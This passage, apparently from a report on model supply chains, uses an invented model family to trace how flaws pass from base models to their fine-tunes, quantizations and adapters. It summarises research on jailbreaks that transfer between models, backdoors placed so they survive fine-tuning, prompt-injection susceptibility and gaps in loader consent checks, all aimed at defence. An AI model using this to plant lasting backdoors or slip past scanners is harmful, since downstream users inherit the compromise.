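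The stronger attack's success depends less on inheritance. Its prompts often worked on more than 60% of requests even when the target came from an unrelated parent, although the success rate was usually higher when the parent matched. Chat models seem to share some weaknesses whatever their ancestry, so a jailbreak discovered in one model may also work on models that aren't descended from it.

Further changes to the fine-tunes made little difference. On the models trained on Alpaca, rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits raised or lowered the stronger attack's success rate by at most 6 points. Additional training on human preferences lowered the rate by 5 to 13 points, so most of the weakness remained.

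The fine-tunes still refused almost all harmful requests that came without a jailbreak. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* found more damage to refusals with some of the same datasets. Differences in the training settings or in how the researchers judged answers may explain the gap. A publisher who tests a derivative only on harmful requests without a jailbreak would miss the inherited weakness.

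### Biases in judgement and social bias

Language models also make systematic errors of judgement that resemble human ones, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. To find out where these errors come from, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B separately on their own family's instruction data and on the other's. They repeated each combination three times and measured 32 biases in the resulting models.

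Models that shared a parent resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are tighter and further apart. Grouping the models by parent gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Even 0.104 is low, so models with the same parent still differed a good deal. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had made and published.

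One of these biases, belief bias, was almost undetectable in the base models. It is the tendency to judge whether an argument is valid by how believable its conclusion seems instead of by its logic. On one version of the test, where 0 means no bias, the pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and the pretrained T5 scored −0.03. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive. The base model had apparently determined the direction of the bias, even though the bias became clear only after fine-tuning. A developer who tests only a base model could therefore miss a flaw of this kind in its derivatives.

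For social biases, such as linking occupations with one gender, the results depend on the kind of fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compares pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions and finds a correlation above 0.98 between their biases, although instruction training lowered the level of bias somewhat. The correlation can stay high when bias falls because a proportional reduction doesn't affect it. If every bias in a model shrank by a third, the correlation between the old and new biases would be exactly 1.

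*Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) lists six earlier studies with contrary results, in which a pretrained model's bias did not predict its bias after fine-tuning for a specific task. Training for one narrow task may change the relevant behaviour more than general instruction training does, and the studies also measured bias in different ways. The high correlation is weaker evidence of inheritance than it seems, because it comes from comparing models only with their own parents. Two unrelated models trained on similar web text might also both associate nursing with women.

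### Risks in popular models on the hub

Most of these experiments used models that researchers had made for the purpose. Chen and colleagues instead tested popular derivatives from Hugging Face, comparing each with its recorded parent on three risks:

- Hallucination, or stating things that the source text does not support, on 10,000 news passages.
- Jailbreaks, on 520 harmful test cases.
- Prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it should only process, such as an email it has to summarise. This test had 4,900 cases.

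Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is worse. The researchers took the 100 fine-tuning links with the most downloads and dropped those in which either model lacked a prompt template, which left 75. The table shows the median and reported range of the child's score minus the parent's.

| Kind of fine-tuning | Links tested | Hallucination | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on examples | 19 | −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.36) | +0.22 (0.16 to 0.36) |
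| Adapters and similar methods | 16 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.00) | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.03) |
| Other or unclear | 40 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 |

Adapters stayed close to their parents, apart from a few outliers on prompt injection. Full fine-tunes became more vulnerable to prompt injection across the whole reported range, so this flaw comes mainly from fine-tuning rather than from the parent. One possible reason is that training a model to follow instructions more readily also makes it more likely to follow an attacker's. The hallucination column is harder to interpret because the paper's formula counts faithful passages while its text treats a higher score as worse, probably due to a mistake in the formula.

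The adapter result should not reassure publishers too much, because it rests on only 16 popular adapters, and the LoRA runs on Alpaca described above weakened refusals every time. LoRA trains few weights, but that can be enough to change how a model responds to harmful requests. The training data probably matters as much as the training method.

Chen and colleagues tested four base models, each quantized to 8, 4 and 2 bits. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions mostly had risks similar to the original's, which agrees with the jailbreak results for quantized fine-tunes. At 2 bits, hallucination generally rose, while jailbreaks and prompt injection often became much less successful. The changes were largest in the two smallest models, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion weights. (The paper's introduction describes jailbreaks as increasing at 2 bits, but its results and chart show a drop.) The lower success rates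 may not mean the models are safer, since a model that has lost much of its ability may be unable to carry out a harmful request.

Merges were the least predictable. In eight groups, the merged model's risk was rarely near the average of its parents' risks and tended to match that of either the best or the worst parent. One merge had almost the same hallucination rate as its worst parent, while two others came close to the rate of their best parent. Someone who merges Tarn-8B with a sound model therefore can't count on halving the microgram error.

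The researchers also checked six longer chains and found that the patterns mostly held over several generations. But these samples are small, and popular models may have more careful publishers than the rest. The study has no comparison group of models with other parents, so if an adapter and its base have equal jailbreak scores, the adapter may have inherited the weakness, or the score may be common among models of that kind.

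### Backdoors that survive or fade

Inheritance is easier to recognise when the flaw is a backdoor, because an unrelated model is very unlikely to respond to the same secret trigger in the same way. Researchers can plant a backdoor in a base model, fine-tune the model on clean data, and check whether the trigger still works.

Backdoors sometimes survive fine-tuning. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoors in models that act as agents survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data. In one test, the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, with the malicious examples removed. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), fine-tuning a backdoored model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, weakened the backdoor, but it still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for one that had started from a clean base, so someone testing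 only the new task would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Whether a flaw survives fine-tuning can depend more on where it sits in the network than on how long the fine-tuning lasts. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tests this on a model that controls robots. A backdoor in the parts of the network that fine-tuning barely changes still worked 95.3% of the time after a user had fine-tuned the model, compared with 10.8% for a backdoor in the parts that change most. An accidental flaw could be in either set of parts, or spread over both, and the model's developer usually won't know which.

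Further training can remove a backdoor even when that isn't its purpose. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B and then trained the model to respond to a different trigger. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. About 15% survived intact, 10% survived in part, and in the remaining 19% the old trigger set off the new behaviour. When the model had up to four backdoors at once, only about 36% disappeared. Ordinary publishers don't train models this way, so the 56% is not an estimate of how often normal fine-tuning removes a backdoor.

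Backdoors are much less likely to pass to a model that receives no weights from the original. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), ordinary backdoors worked almost perfectly in image classifiers but almost never in new classifiers trained to imitate them on clean images, a method called distillation. The paper also presents a new kind of backdoor that did carry over, so distillation does not guarantee a clean model.

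### What share of derivatives inherits a flaw

No published study seems to have measured what share of the derivatives on a hub inherit any particular flaw through the weights, and the existing percentages are measures of other things.

| Type of flaw | Best available result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 9% to 40% with a standard attack on the parent, 63% to 89% with a stronger one | harmful requests for which the parent's prompt also worked on its fine-tunes |
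| Backdoors | 11% to 95% in one robot model, about 40% in one language model | attempts in which the trigger still worked after fine-tuning |
| Social bias | correlation above 0.98 after instruction training, none in older studies of single-task models | similarity between parent and child |
| Hallucination | median change of 0.00 in adapters and −0.06 in full fine-tunes | difference in score between parent and child |
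| Factual errors, such as confused units | no direct measurement | |

A success rate of 40% could mean that a backdoor works every time in 40% of derivatives, or 40% of the time in all of them. To estimate the share of derivatives that are flawed, researchers would have to decide how often a model must fail to count as flawed, then test a random sample from the hub. That share would also depend on the mix of derivatives, since a family of mostly 4-bit quantizations would probably keep more of its parent model's flaws than a family of full fine-tunes.

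*On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 study that estimated a fine-tuned model's chance of inheriting its parent's adversarial and backdoor vulnerabilities at about 50%. A table in the same paper gives the figure as "at least 50%" and also includes data poisoning. The estimate predates most of the chat models now on the hub and does not cover factual errors.

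Tarn can test the derivatives for a known flaw itself, which would be more informative than any general figure. The weights are public, so it needs neither a reply from the student nor access to the medical letters. Tarn-Clinic would be a sensible place to start, because full fine-tuning could have made the error more or less common. If Tarn-Clinic has the error, Tarn-Clinic-4bit very probably has it too. Tarn-Contracts still runs on Tarn-8B's own weights and is likely to make the same mistake, though a firm that drafts contracts may never ask it about a dose.

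## Flaws in files, code and templates, and repairs made outside the model

Tarn-Clinic may inherit the microgram error because it started from Tarn-8B's weights. Whether it also inherits a flaw in the other files depends on what the software writes when the student saves the model. Some of these flaws are easier to handle because the program that loads a model can make an old file safe without the publisher's help.

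### What saving a derivative copies

Most publishers save a model with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for training and running models. According to Hugging Face, one command writes the weights to model.safetensors and the settings to config.json. It creates new files even if the weights came from an old pickle file.

If that pickle file contained a hidden command, loading it may have run the command on the student's computer. But the library writes only the weights to the new file, so the command is not copied, even if the student saves in the older pickle format.

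There are exceptions. Someone who copies the parent's file without loading it, as a backup account might, copies the command too. A command that has already run on the student's computer could also tamper with whatever the student saves next. Some formats also store the network's operations with its weights. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes architectural backdoors, which are in the network's design instead of its weights. Further training changes the weights but not the design, so a derivative saved in the same format would probably keep such a backdoor.

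Bundled Python code is the least predictable part. Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* explains that saving a model also copies its Python files if the developer has registered them with the library. This has often gone wrong. *Interest in preprocessing utilities for multifile model uploads*, a 2026 Hugging Face forum post, lists related bug reports going back to 2022, when fine-tunes of the code-writing model SantaCoder lacked the Python files they needed. The language model Falcon had a similar problem in 2023. The library's developers made a major correction in 2025, but a 2026 report describes a saved model that loaded the wrong Python file.

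If the library doesn't copy the code, the derivative's settings may refer to the code in the base's repository. In *Cannot load finetuned model due to changes in *_RW.py files*, marcovirgolin reported that a Falcon model they had fine-tuned stopped loading after Falcon's developers renamed their code files, because the software was looking for a file that no longer existed. Asking for an earlier version of the repository did not help.

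A repair can also reach users through the same link. If Tarn-Clinic refers to the loading script in Tarn's repository and Tarn fixes a security hole in it, the clinic model's users can get the corrected script even though the student has left. If the student's repository has its own copy of the script, that copy remains vulnerable.

| Part of Tarn-8B | What the software does when the student saves Tarn-Clinic | Whether a flaw carries over |
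|---|---|---|
| Weights | writes the retrained numbers to a new file | Flawed behaviour may. A command hidden in a pickle file normally does not. |
| Settings | writes the current values to a new file | A wrong value normally does. |
| Tokenizer and chat template | saves a copy | Yes, unless the student replaced the faulty part. |
| Bundled Python code | copies the files, or refers to the ones in Tarn's repository | Yes, but only a reference can pick up Tarn's later correction. |

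A reference to Tarn's script also exposes users to any harmful change in it. Hugging Face strongly encourages people who load bundled code to specify an exact commit so that the code cannot change without their knowledge, but this also keeps out corrections.

### Flagged models and their children

Nguyen and colleagues studied how often models with a security warning have descendants. They used a database from Protect AI, a security company that scans models on Hugging Face. In January 2026 the database listed 16,977 models with at least one of three threats: code that runs when the model loads, an architectural backdoor, or an unsafe operation that runs when the model is in use. The researchers then followed the base_model tags to each model's parents and children.

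Only 136 of the flagged models (0.8%) had a declared child, compared with 2.7% of models in Chen and colleagues' count of the whole hub. Those 136 models had 419 children in total, 43 of which were also flagged.

The scanner flagged 43 of the 419 children, or 10%. This is not the share that inherited a flaw, because the other 376 include models that the scanner never examined. If it had examined only a quarter of the 419, for example, it would have flagged 43 of about 105, or 41%.

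A flag on both parent and child does not prove inheritance either, because it may concern only the file format. YOLO11, a model for finding objects in images, has 100 children, the most of any flagged model. Its developer's software, Ultralytics, loads models through pickle, so a fine-tune of YOLO11 will probably be another pickle file whatever the parent contained. The average also depends heavily on a few families, since YOLO11 and three other parents account for 206 of the 419 children.

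Children of flagged models seem to be flagged unusually often. In January 2026, less than 1% of the hub's about 2.1 million models had a flag. But related models often share a file format and training software, which could explain the difference even if no hidden code passes from parent to child.

The links in the other direction point the same way. Of the flagged models, 3,765 declared a parent, and only 57 of those had a parent with a flag. In more than 98% of cases, then, the derivative had a warning and its parent did not. Some of the parents may never have had a scan, but the result fits the way the software saves models: many of these problems probably began in the derivative's own files. (The 57 and the 43 ought to match, since both count flagged models with flagged parents. The two searches may have covered different kinds of link.)

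Far more people use the flagged models directly than build on them. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of them mentioned in the code of 5,040 public GitHub projects, and 657 in Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts. A mention is not always dangerous, since the most frequently mentioned model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests.

### The distilbert-student family

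Nguyen and colleagues describe in detail a family of models that starts with lxyuan/distilbert-student, their short name for a model that classifies text as positive or negative. The model has more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run code when loaded, yet 449 GitHub projects mention it and 82 Spaces use it. Five of those projects distribute container images that include it.

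The model has 24 fine-tuned children with 11,925 downloads, more than half the total for all 419 children of flagged models. Only four of the 24 have moved to safetensors. The others still use .bin files, PyTorch's older format, which relies on pickle. Most of the children had not been scanned, but several triggered warnings about the code their files import. Nguyen and colleagues take these as a sign that the original vulnerability may have spread.

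The import warnings may have come from harmless pickle files, such as the record of settings that training programs often save. Each publisher who fine-tuned the model and saved the result wrote a new weights file, so any command hidden in the parent's file should not have carried over. Someone would have to compare the suspicious instructions in the parent's file with those in the children's to find out. If the same unusual instruction appeared in the parent's file and a child's, the child's publisher probably copied the file.

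The flag on the parent also doesn't prove that anyone attacked it. Nguyen and colleagues list the reliability of automatic security labels as a limitation of their study.

In any case, converting the other 20 children to safetensors would remove the risk from their weights files. The conversion is easy, but some of their publishers may no longer be active.

### Safer defaults in loading software

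Users do not have to wait for those publishers, because the loading software controls how the files are handled. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that Transformers loads a safetensors file whenever the repository has one, even alongside a pickle file. If there is only a pickle file, the library by default loads only weights and a few simple types of data, according to Hugging Face. A pickle file that contains an instruction to run a command should fail to load. The library also does not run Python code bundled with a model unless the user sets the trust_remote_code option.

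These defaults apply to every model a user loads with the library, including orphaned derivatives. If Tarn-Clinic were stored as a pickle file, a hospital using a recent version of Transformers would have this protection even if the student had not opened the repository for years.

The library also now saves in safetensors by default, so a publisher who fine-tunes a model from a pickle file gets a safetensors file unless they choose otherwise. The old format therefore tends to disappear as people build new models from old ones. For a time, the library preferred safetensors for loading but still saved in the older format, which may be why so many models derived from distilbert-student are .bin files.

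How much code in use benefits from these defaults is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues examined how GitHub projects load 289 of the flagged models and found 553 places where the method of loading matched the model's reported flaw. Of these, 533 concerned pickle files:

- In 272 places, the developer had used a function that the researchers classed as having no safeguard, such as the Ultralytics loader for YOLO models.
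- In the other 261, a safeguard existed, but the developer had switched it off or left out the option that requests it.

The second figure probably overstates the danger, because a developer who leaves out an option gets the library's default, and recent versions of Transformers default to the safe setting. The first figure may also be too high, because it includes Transformers' pipeline function, which loads models through the library's ordinary loader. Exposure depends on which version of Transformers each project's users have installed, and the researchers did not run the code.

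Bundled code is harder to make safe by default because some models cannot run without it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model hubs. It also examined some 600 discussions among developers and found persistent confusion about what it means to run such code. If Tarn-Clinic includes a script with a security hole, Transformers requires the user's consent before running it, which gives the user a chance to read the code. Once the user agrees, the script runs with the hole still in it.

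No comparable default exists for a faulty chat template, because the loader cannot detect the fault. A user can supply a better template when running Tarn-Clinic, but has to know that one is needed.

### Converting old files to safetensors

Hugging Face also runs a bot, SFconvertbot, that makes safetensors copies of pickle weights and offers them to the publisher as a pull request. If the publisher accepts, everyone who downloads the model gets the safer file, but the request stays open if the publisher has left.

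Transformers lets users load a model from an unmerged pull request, an option that Hugging Face describes as a way for people to test their own changes. Someone who depends on Tarn-Clinic could therefore run the converted copy without waiting for the student. They would have to know that the pull request existed and check who had made it, since anyone can open one and its weights might not match the original's.

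Automatic conversion may skip models with bundled code. The forum post on custom code lists a 2025 change to Transformers titled "Stop autoconverting custom code checkpoints".

It is not clear how far the conversion has got. There seems to be no published count of the requests the bot has opened or publishers have merged, nor a current figure for the share of models on the hub that use safetensors. The closest number comes from *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), a study of developers' security discussions that excluded 86,421 discussions and issues raised by 36 bot accounts from its analysis. That total combines Hugging Face with GitHub and does not separate conversion requests from other automated messages.

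The missing count would also help researchers estimate how many publishers still look after their models. The bot has sent much the same simple request to many publishers, and the hub shows whether each request is open, merged or closed. The share that publishers answered would give a rough estimate without anybody having to write to them. It would be imperfect because an attentive publisher might ignore a bot. The researchers would also have to limit the sample to derivatives, and to requests that publishers had had time to answer.

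### Scanning and warnings on the hub

Hugging Face scans every repository for malware and also shows results from outside companies, including Protect AI and JFrog. The outside scanners may not cover everything, which would explain why most of distilbert-student's children had no scan. Scanning also misses some threats. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which disguised pickle files got past detection tools.

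A warning on a model's page does not stop people from using the model. Many never see it because their programs download the files directly, and they may have last visited the page before the scanner flagged the model. Nguyen and colleagues found no mechanism that alerts developers when their code loads a model with a known vulnerability.

They suggest putting the warning in the download software. Projects built on different libraries, including Keras, TensorFlow and Ultralytics, often fetch their models through the same few Hugging Face functions. If those functions displayed a warning or asked for approval when a program requested a flagged model, users of all those libraries would see it. This would also work for orphaned derivatives, since the publisher would not have to do anything.

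Hugging Face could go further and block the download. That would protect people who ignore warnings, but it would also break every program that depends on the model. If the flag were a false alarm, an active publisher could appeal, but an orphaned derivative might have nobody to do so.

### Flaws in the loading libraries

The software that loads models also has flaws. In 2026, researchers found several in the check meant to stop bundled code from running without consent.

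*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes a group of flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio generators. The library checked a repository for custom code in one step and loaded the code in another. An attacker could arrange the files so that the check found nothing and the loader still ran the attacker's code. Zaban and Shani's company, Zafran, reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and Hugging Face released a corrected version, 0.38.0, on 30 April. The new version checks for custom code at the point where it loads the code.

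Anyone who runs one of the thousands of FLUX.1-dev derivatives with the new version of Diffusers has the corrected check, so Hugging Face did not have to contact any of the models' publishers. Zaban and Shani estimate that Diffusers is installed close to 200,000 times a day, though many of those installations are probably automated.

Three flaws in Transformers also received public identifiers in 2026:

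| Identifier | What was wrong | Affected versions | First corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | downloaded code could run without consent | all before 5.3.0 | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-5241 | the code for one model type, LightGlue, handled the consent setting unsafely | 4.53.0 until the fix | 5.5.0 |
| CVE-2026-80047 | the library saved a downloaded Python file to disk before asking for consent | 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | 5.17.0 |

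OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* gives the details of the first flaw, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* gives those of the second. No version before 5.17.0 is free of all three. Upgrading to 5.5.0 fixed the first two but not the third.

The last flaw was less direct than the others because the library still prompted the user before running the file. But the file stayed on the computer even if the user refused, and the library might run it later while loading a model the user trusted.

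The public warning about it also needed correcting. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, notified Hugging Face on 4 August. On 1 September it published *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026), listing versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected and reporting that no patch was available. In a revision dated 24 September, CERT/CC changed the range to 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 and recommended updating to 5.17.0 or later. Someone with version 5.10 would have wrongly concluded from the first notice that they were safe.

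Updating the library may not remove files that the old version saved, so it is still sensible to inspect or clear the folder where the library stores downloaded code, as the first notice advised.

A library fix protects only the people who install it. Transformers and Diffusers are ordinary software packages, so the research on npm applies more closely to them than to weights, and it suggests that many users will keep the old version for months. Large organisations also have their own procedures, and Red Hat's *Bug 2477491 (CVE-2026-44827)* (2026), the company's internal record of one of the Diffusers flaws, still had the status "NEW" on 9 July, ten weeks after the fix came out. This shows only that the company had not closed the case, not that any Red Hat product was still vulnerable.

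The fix does not help people who run models with other software. For example, many quantized derivatives are in the GGUF format, and their users often run them with programs that do not use Transformers.

An orphaned derivative can keep a user from updating the library that runs it. Li and colleagues found that some models need repairs before they will run with the standard code. Suppose Tarn-Clinic works with version 4.57 of Transformers but not with 5.17.0. A publisher would update a maintained model, but Tarn-Clinic is orphaned, so the hospital that relies on it has to repair it, replace it, or stay on a version of the library with known security flaws.

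## What happens to derivatives when a base model is corrected or withdrawn

Suppose Tarn retrains Tarn-8B until it no longer confuses micrograms with milligrams, and uploads the new weights to the same repository. Anyone who downloads Tarn-8B after that gets the correction. Of the three derivatives, only the adapter can change without any work by its publisher.

### The invented family after a correction

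The settings file of Tarn-Contracts names Tarn-8B but gives no revision, so the loading software fetches the new base the next time somebody installs the adapter on a fresh computer. A server already running the adapter keeps the old weights in memory until somebody restarts it.

The firm trained the adapter's two matrices, *B* and *A*, to work with the old weights. If *W* is one of the old weight matrices and *Δ* is Tarn's correction to it, the user now runs

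*W* + *Δ* + *s*·*BA*

The combined model contains the whole correction and everything the adapter learned, but nobody has tested them together. The training program set *B* and *A* by measuring the errors of *W* + *s*·*BA*, without *Δ*. If Tarn changed the weights only slightly, the adapter will probably still draft contracts about as well as before. If Tarn retrained the base model for a long time, the adapter may do noticeably worse. No error message would appear, because the new matrices have the same shape as the old ones.

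Tarn-Clinic keeps its old weights until somebody repeats the fine-tuning on the corrected base, and the hobbyist has to wait for that before remaking Tarn-Clinic-4bit. Someone who merged Tarn-8B with another company's model by averaging their weights can rerun the merging program on the corrected weights if they kept the recipe. But if one of the merged models was Tarn-Clinic, they have to wait for the student too.

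A correction to the weights therefore reaches a derivative only if that derivative and every model between it and the base are remade. If each publisher independently remakes their model with probability *q*, the share of models corrected *k* steps from the base is *q*ᵏ. With *q* at one half, that is 50% of the children, 25% of the grandchildren and 12.5% of the next generation. The share may be higher in real chains where one person publishes several generations.

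A correction to a small file can reach a derivative without passing through the models in between. If the student copied Tarn's chat template unchanged, the hobbyist can copy the corrected template directly from Tarn into Tarn-Clinic-4bit, even if the student never updates their own model.

| Derivative | After a correction to the base's weights | After a correction to the base's chat template |
|---|---|---|
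| Adapter with no revision in its settings | loads the new weights, untested | gets the new template if it has none of its own |
| Adapter with a fixed revision | loads the old weights until somebody changes the revision | gets the old template until somebody changes the revision |
| Fine-tune | keeps the old weights until somebody retrains it | keeps its copy until somebody replaces the file |
| Quantization | keeps the old weights until somebody quantizes a corrected parent | keeps its copy, which in a GGUF file is inside the model file itself |
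| Merge | keeps the old weights until somebody reruns the merge with corrected parents | keeps its copy until somebody replaces the file |

All this assumes that Tarn replaces the files in the original repository. If it publishes the corrected model in a new repository, as many developers do, even the adapter keeps loading the old base.

### Pinning a version

Pinning a model means specifying an exact commit when loading it. The software then fetches the files as they stood at that commit, even if the publisher has since uploaded new ones. A hospital that has tested a model on a thousand letters has good reason to pin it, because an unannounced change could invalidate the tests. Pinning also protects against a stranger who takes over an abandoned account name.

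Pinning also keeps out corrections. A pinned Tarn-Contracts will keep loading the base that confuses the units until somebody edits its settings. Programmers who pin software packages often have a bot that proposes newer versions, and they run their tests before accepting one. A publisher could likewise watch the base model's repository and try the adapter on each new commit before moving the pin. An orphaned adapter has nobody to do this, so it keeps the known flaw if its publisher pinned the base, and otherwise takes in every later change, good or bad.

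Users of Tarn-Contracts can load the base separately, at whichever revision they prefer, and attach the adapter to it. But they need to know which revision is better, and version names on the hub are little help. Ajibode and colleagues found 148 different naming conventions among language models. Where names did distinguish major from minor versions, the kinds of change in the two did not differ significantly, so the researchers suspect that publishers often choose the numbers arbitrarily. Programmers expect a step from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3 in software to be a small repair, but on a model hub the same step might be a corrected typo or a new set of weights.

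### Llama 3 and the llama.cpp tokenizer

The program llama.cpp runs language models on ordinary computers, usually from GGUF files. In spring 2024 it had a fault that affected Llama 3, Meta's new model family, although Meta's weights were not at fault. Before a tokenizer looks up its numbered pieces, it splits the text into words, numbers and punctuation by fixed rules. The rules in llama.cpp differed from those of Llama 3's own tokenizer, so the model could receive text split in ways that did not occur in its training data.

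The developers worked on a correction in late April 2024 and merged it as a set of 61 commits, llama.cpp's *llama : improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support* (2024). The code in llama.cpp's *llama : fix BPE pre-tokenization* changes both the program and the script that converts models to GGUF. The new script works in three steps:

1. It runs a test string full of emoji, digits, spaces and contractions through the model's original tokenizer.
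2. It computes a fingerprint of the result and looks it up in a list of known tokenizers. If the fingerprint isn't there, the conversion stops with an error.
3. It writes the name of the matching rules into the header of the GGUF file, where the program can find it.

Files from before the change have no such entry. When llama.cpp opens one, it uses default rules and prints a warning that the output will be worse and that the user should consider regenerating the model. Updating llama.cpp was therefore not enough to fix these files. In *May need reconversion*, posted on one derivative's page, the user concedo wrote that all Llama 3 models might need converting and quantizing again. The maintainer responded by adding instructions to the model card for getting the correct behaviour.

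The tools for making new files needed the correction too. ggml.ai, the organisation behind llama.cpp, runs an app on Hugging Face that many people use to convert models. In *improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support*, hus960 pointed out that the app still lacked the change, and a member of ggml.ai then rebuilt it. Until then, a publisher using the app could have made a new quantization with the old fault.

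The new header entry made some later corrections easier because it holds only the name of the rules, while the rules themselves are part of the program. When users found another fault in the Llama 3 rules, some thought they needed new quantizations. A comment reproduced in *You think you could re-quant with the regex fix?* explains that they only had to change one pattern in llama.cpp's code and compile it again. A fault in what the conversion script writes into the file can require converting the model again. llama.cpp's *llama : fix pre-tokenization of non-special added tokens* made Google's Gemma models handle HTML tags and repeated spaces properly, but the developers note that it "unfortunately requires model re-conversion".

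The number of faulty Llama 3 files that remain is unknown. Chen and colleagues recorded 9,261 models in the Meta-Llama-3-8B family in June 2025 and report that quantization made up 38.9% of the operations. That would be about 3,600 quantizations if the percentage covered every model, but it may cover only some of them. The Qwen1.5-0.5B family has 32,554 models, yet their percentages for it are exactly what 107 models would produce. Many of the Llama 3 quantizations were also made after the correction or use a format other than GGUF.

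A direct count would be fairly easy. The entry is in the header at the start of the file, so a program could check thousands of models without downloading their weights. Files without the entry would be those that nobody had converted again, and download counts would show how many people still fetch them.

### Phi-4 and a correction with its own fault

Microsoft's Phi-4 is a language model with 14 billion weights. Unsloth makes software for fine-tuning and repackages other developers' models. On 10 January 2025, its *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025) reported several mistakes in the files that accompany Phi-4.

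One mistake affected how Phi-4 stops. A chat model ends its answer by producing a special token, and the software stops generating when that token is on its list of stop tokens. Phi-4's tokenizer used the same end-of-text token to mark the beginning and end of a text and to pad short training examples to the length of longer ones. According to Unsloth, the end marker should have been the token that closes a turn in a conversation. Using one token for both padding and ending could also harm fine-tunes, because training programs ignore padding when they calculate the model's error, so the model may never learn to stop. The chat template also had an error: it always opened a new turn for the model, even when the software had not requested one.

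In *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, Microsoft developer gugarosa turned the suggestions into a pull request and ran extra tests before merging it. When a user worried that a new end token might disrupt the model, gugarosa replied that Microsoft was testing for this, since Phi-4 had seen the end-of-text token in pretraining, which could cause the problems the user described.

The correction to Microsoft's *phi-4* changed only three settings files, about 18 kilobytes in total, and left the 29 gigabytes of weights as first uploaded. One of the three, *generation_config.json*, lists the tokens that tell the software to stop generating text. It originally listed both the end-of-text token and the end-of-turn token, but the corrected version lists only the end-of-turn token.

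This caused a new fault. In *Intermittent nonsensical output*, ben-ubi reported asking the updated model for the capital of France. It answered correctly, then continued with a physics exercise in Hindi. ben-ubi could not reproduce the fault without the tokenizer changes, and restoring the second stop token seemed to fix it.

Microsoft explains the problem in a later pull request to *phi-4*. The model ends many short answers with the end-of-text token, which the earlier correction had removed from the list of stop tokens. After naming Paris, for example, it gives that token a probability of 72%, against 27% for the end-of-turn token. Software that always picks the most likely token therefore picks end-of-text, and generation continues to the length limit. The pull request restores end-of-text as a stop token and keeps the rest of the earlier correction. Microsoft's tests included Transformers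 5.13, so the pull request dates from 2026, more than a year after the first correction.

Neither pinning Phi-4's first upload nor taking the latest version would have spared users every fault. The first upload had both stop tokens, but its padding and template contained mistakes. The latest version fixed those mistakes but produced runaway answers.

Derivatives of Phi-4 inherited different versions of its stop-token setting. The *generation_config.json* files in kostakoff's full copy and kyr0's fine-tune list the single stop token. The same file in rootflo's copy of a 4-bit quantization lists both tokens, as Microsoft's first upload did.

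| Version of the settings file | Stop tokens | Padding token |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, first upload | end-of-text and end-of-turn | none listed |
| Microsoft, after the first correction | end-of-turn | a separate, unused token |
| Microsoft, proposed second correction | end-of-text and end-of-turn | a separate, unused token |
| kostakoff, full copy | end-of-turn | a separate, unused token |
| kyr0, fine-tune | end-of-turn | token number 0 |
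| rootflo, copy of a quantization | end-of-text and end-of-turn | none listed |

The copy of the quantization seems not to have received the first correction, so it doesn't have the fault that correction introduced. kostakoff's copy needs the second correction. The fine-tune may not need it, because training could have taught the model to finish with the end-of-turn token, but only a test would show whether it did.

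Some publishers acted on the first correction. *Llamacpp imatrix Quantizations of phi-4*, by bartowski, lists Unsloth's tokenizer fixes under "What's new", and the repository had 11,420 downloads in a month. In *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*, a single user request was enough to get the changes adopted in an abliterated Phi-4, one with its refusals suppressed, because its publisher was still reading the page. The publisher replies that they have adopted the changes but have not yet had a chance to verify the result.

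These examples are not a representative sample. The page for DevQuasar's *microsoft.phi-4-GGUF* at one point showed 118 declared quantizations of Phi-4, and nobody seems to have checked which settings each one has. Microsoft's own *phi-4* had 760,936 downloads in a month, so the second correction would reach many people even if no derivative adopted it.

Other developers also correct stop tokens after release. dkundel-openai and pcuenq added a third stop token to the settings file for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which the model produces when it calls an outside tool. Anyone who had already copied the file has to make the same change by hand.

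### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

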